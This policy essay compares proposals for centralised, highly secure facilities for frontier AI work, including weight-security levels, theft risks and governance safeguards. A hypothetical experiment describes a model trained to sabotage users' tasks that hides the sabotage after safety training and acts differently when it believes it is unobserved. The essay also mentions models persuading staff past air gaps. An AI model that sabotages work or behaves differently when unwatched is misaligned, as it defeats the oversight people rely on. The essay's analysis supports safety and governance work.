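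Hammond wants the government to train models larger than companies could profitably build, so that researchers can discover dangers years earlier without slowing AI down. He accepts that such a model might become superintelligent, but would rather find out under controlled conditions. This is risky because an air gap can't stop a model from persuading the people who work with it. It would also be expensive. Hammond puts the cost of the original Manhattan Project at $24 billion in today's money, an amount OpenAI now spends in about three and a half months.

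Ian Hogarth, an investor who later chaired the taskforce that became UK AISI, proposed a stricter version in the Financial Times in April 2023. In his essay, which Today in the Markets reprinted as *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, he imagines "The Island", an air-gapped site where experts would do all the work on AI that might exceed human control. Trying to build such AI anywhere else would be illegal. Companies could sell a system "off-island" only once it was provably safe. Regulators would treat narrower AI much like new medicines.

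Nobody can yet prove that a large language model is safe, so either nothing would leave the island or officials would have to accept weaker evidence. Hogarth doesn't say whether companies would keep separate teams there. If they did, the island would resemble Hammond's project, but Hogarth's wish to turn the companies into "a Cern-like organisation" suggests something closer to a merger.

IFP's more recent and less coercive proposal is for the US government to own highly secure data centres that private partners would help run, as they do at the Department of Energy's national laboratories. The first centres would be small and would run models but not train large ones. In an emergency, a company could also move a model there if it discovered after training that the model was too dangerous to keep in an ordinary data centre. Congress could later require companies to use these centres or leave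 the choice to them.

### Where partial consolidation ends

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) call for the third design in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Under an international treaty, MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member countries would ban training runs outside MAGIC that exceed a set amount of compute, make cloud companies enforce the ban, and restrict chip exports to countries that refused to join. MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as existing ones and build more capable ones only after proving the initial models safe.

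Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ calculations, which they expected to lower as algorithms improved. Training GPT-4 took about 21 times that number. The largest award in the 2026 call for Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer would provide enough computing time for about twice the limit, so a ban at that level would now cover some university research.

The ban makes MAGIC a full consolidation, whether or not everyone works in one building. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that MAGIC could be a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. It would still be a monopoly, because nobody outside the network could build a frontier model. Conversely, five companies could share a building and remain rivals. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage also argues for the third design, in which frontier developers would merge their work into one highly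 secure project.

### What it takes to keep out a state

RAND (2024) defined five security levels for model weights in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs | Extra login checks and basic staff training |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Outside security reviews, and weights kept only on servers |
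| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees | Tighter control of access to the weights, and two independent layers of defence |
| 4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state agencies | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and four layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, and eight layers |

RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting outdated software to bribery and armed break-ins. An attacker may need only one, so a facility with excellent software security could still lose its weights if a guard takes a bribe.

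*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) sets out draft rules for the fifth security level, written with help from security staff at AI companies. The rules assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Companies would keep model weights in "enclaves", each inside a single building, on a network with no outside connections. Staff would have to test and approve every program before it ran in an enclave, and could enter the most sensitive areas only in pairs.

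Hardware would also limit how fast data could leave an enclave. At about 50 kilobytes per second, copying out a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro would take a year. Researchers could still easily send out a report, since that rate allows around 8,000 words of text per second, but they would have to carry anything much larger out on encrypted drives. The limit would make training across several sites very difficult, and a single site with as many chips as OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would need more than a gigawatt of power.

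In 2024, RAND judged that the fifth security level could not yet be reached and expected that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it. IFP recommends two to three years of government work on the necessary technology and estimates that full-scale secure data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach the fifth level within six months of deciding to.

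RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic about sites that only run finished models, which engineers could build now with proven technology. These sites would use fixed software and limited connections, whereas researchers constantly change their software. A shared facility could therefore probably secure a dangerous model before it could secure the training of a new one.

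It is uncertain how much protection these measures would provide. Of the 32 experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 report, some thought the measures at the third level would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

Staffing the facility could be as hard as building it. In *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, Tschirhart and Stockton (2025) report that government background checks can take months or years. By some measures, nearly half of the top AI researchers come from China, and the project might be unable to clear many of them. Others might refuse to live at a remote site. But Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, told Tschirhart and Stockton that most staff wouldn't have to work in isolation, because most research doesn't require direct access to a frontier model's weights.

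### One site as defence and as target

A shared site could make theft less likely or more damaging, depending on what the companies keep elsewhere. If each of five developers has an independent 10 percent chance of losing its weights to a foreign state, the chance of at least one theft is 41 percent. If they also keep copies of their newest models at a shared site with only a 5 percent chance of theft, the overall chance rises to 44 percent, and the chance that the thief gets all five models rises from one in 100,000 to about 5 percent.

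Under the second design, the most dangerous models would exist only at the shared site. The chance that a thief got any of them would be 5 percent instead of 41 percent. Attackers would try harder, and Tschirhart and Stockton think that rivals of the United States would see almost any effort to infiltrate such a project as justified. But on these figures, keeping the models at five separate companies would be safer only if the extra effort raised the chance of theft at the site above 41 percent.

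A shared site is easier to defend if it replaces less secure copies of the models, but it is a more valuable target if it only adds another copy. A facility just for safety research could limit the danger by holding older models or letting researchers run experiments on the companies' own machines. Neither approach would protect a single site from bombing or sabotage, which could stop everyone's work at once.

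Companies could also get much of this protection without sharing a site, because the network that Thiergart and colleagues describe can span several places and each developer could build its own enclaves. By sharing a site, the developers could pay for one set of guards, shielded buildings and background checks instead of five. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* adds that security is simpler and cheaper to build in from the start, and warns that the data centres now under construction are not on track to withstand advanced state attacks. NIST released a first draft of standards for such sites in the summer of 2026, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

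### One dangerous experiment from proposal to publication

Suppose Anthropic's researchers want to train a model to sabotage its users' work, then test whether ordinary safety training removes this behaviour or only teaches the model to hide it. Hammond wants the government to support such experiments because he thinks they are too risky for a private company. He does not specify many of the procedures, so some of the steps below come from other proposals.

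Anthropic first describes the experiment to the project's officials, who classify it as red because it would deliberately make a frontier model dangerous. The experiment then needs approval. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends a board of technical experts with legal power from Congress to approve or reject new training runs. Suppose such a board approves a month on 10,000 H100-equivalents, about half the compute used to train GPT-4, and specifies results that would require the researchers to stop at once.

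Anthropic brings a copy of its model to the site on encrypted drives. Staff check the training data for hidden attacks before it enters the enclave. Researchers from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI then train the model and give it tasks on an imitation of a company's network. Agents in UK AISI's July 2026 test reached real organisations, but this site is air-gapped, so the model has no network connection through which to do the same.

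Suppose the model sabotages 60 percent of its tasks before safety training and 3 percent afterwards, but still sabotages 40 percent when it believes nobody is watching. The researchers also develop a monitor that reads the model's internal activity and catches nine out of ten cases. Project officials and company representatives then decide what may leave:

| Result | What happens to it |
| --- | --- |
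| The finding that safety training mostly hid the sabotage | The researchers publish it |
| The monitor | Every developer receives it, once reviewers have removed details about Anthropic's model |
| The recipe for training a saboteur | It stays at the site for approved researchers |
| The saboteur's weights | They stay in the enclave until other researchers have repeated the tests, and staff then delete them |
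| A shortcut that made training cheaper | Reviewers forbid anyone to take it out, but Google's and OpenAI's researchers already know it |

The shortcut is the hardest result to contain. Hausenloy and colleagues foresaw a similar problem at MAGIC, where a method for making small models more capable could also strengthen the largest ones. They proposed checking all research before sharing it, even with researchers from member countries. A review can keep files from leaving the facility, but Google's researcher would still remember the idea. The project could use neutral staff for such experiments or bar visitors from related work for some months afterwards, but either would make companies less willing to send their best people.

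Anthropic keeps its original model, its customers and all its green and orange work. It loses some secrecy and probably some time compared with running the experiment in its own laboratory. The other developers get a tested monitor that they might never have built. Officials could also require them to use it, since agreeing on common safety rules is one of the project's first tasks. The Alignment Project has no such power over the companies that benefit from its research.

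### What the operator would control

The director of a facility for safety research would decide which experiments got compute, which researchers saw which models, and perhaps when they could publish. The director would have considerable influence over the research field but little over the AI industry, because an unhappy developer could withdraw its models.

The second design would give its operator much more power. Officials could decide which company trained its next model, and when, by moving the red line. They could make a company that criticised them wait for machine time while a friendly one went ahead. They would also see every company's confidential plans while training government models in the same data centres. Hammond presents these government models as a hedge against corporate power, but his plan also needs equally strong protection against government power.

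Hastings-Woodhouse proposes safeguards for a fully centralised government project that would also suit this one. The expert board's decisions would bind the project's managers, and a separate audit team would examine how they handled risk. Staff could raise objections anonymously through a representative, and somebody would have to resolve each objection, not just record it. The project would also prepare for an attempt by insiders to seize power. The second design also has a check that a merger lacks, because staff from competing companies would be well placed to notice secret loyalties in a model and have a motive to report them.

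MAGIC's operator would have the usual power of a merged project, as well as a monopoly on advanced AI and control over who benefited from it. Member countries would oversee the operator together, but a company or country that disagreed with its decisions could not legally build an alternative.

### The three designs and the six benefits

| Benefit | Safety research only | The riskiest work | All frontier development |
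| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less race pressure | Little change | Less for red work, but companies still race below the line | Very little racing while the ban holds |
| Fewer places where danger can arise | No, and one more site may hold frontier models | Only if companies share training runs | One project |
| Safety findings reach every developer | Yes, but companies can ignore them | Yes, and officials can require their use | Yes, within the project |
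| More people and compute for safety | A large gain | A large gain, unless stronger models absorb it | Potentially the largest gain |
| Stronger security | Worse if the site holds copies of the newest models | Much better for the most dangerous models | Better for weights, but with one main target |
| Ability to slow down together | Better evidence for a pause | Officials can stop all red work at once | One decision |

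The second design comes closest to a merger, but how close depends on whether the companies combine their training runs or only share a building. In the running example of five developers, suppose that four percentage points of each one's 5 percent risk come from red work and one from everything else. If the companies replace their five red programmes with one joint programme that has a 4 percent risk, the overall risk falls from 22.6 to 8.7 percent, which is 79 percent of the reduction a merger would achieve.

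If each company instead runs its own red programme at the site, with the same 4 percent risk, the overall risk hardly changes. But if better containment halved the risk of each red programme to 2 percent, the overall risk would fall to 14 percent, which captures 49 percent of the benefit. A joint programme captures the most benefit, but it is also the version closest to full consolidation, because it would leave the companies with little frontier training of their own.

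Researchers who work side by side would also know which company was ahead, and close rivals might respond by taking more risks. Officials could stop them above the red line, but below it, a company that learned it was behind could still cut its testing short to release a product first.

An American site would not include Chinese developers. Hammond wanted the United States to develop the rules at home before seeking an international version, but if officials stopped all red work for six months, China could use the time to catch up. Hogarth's island and MAGIC would avoid this problem only if China accepted the same ban and other countries could check that it complied.
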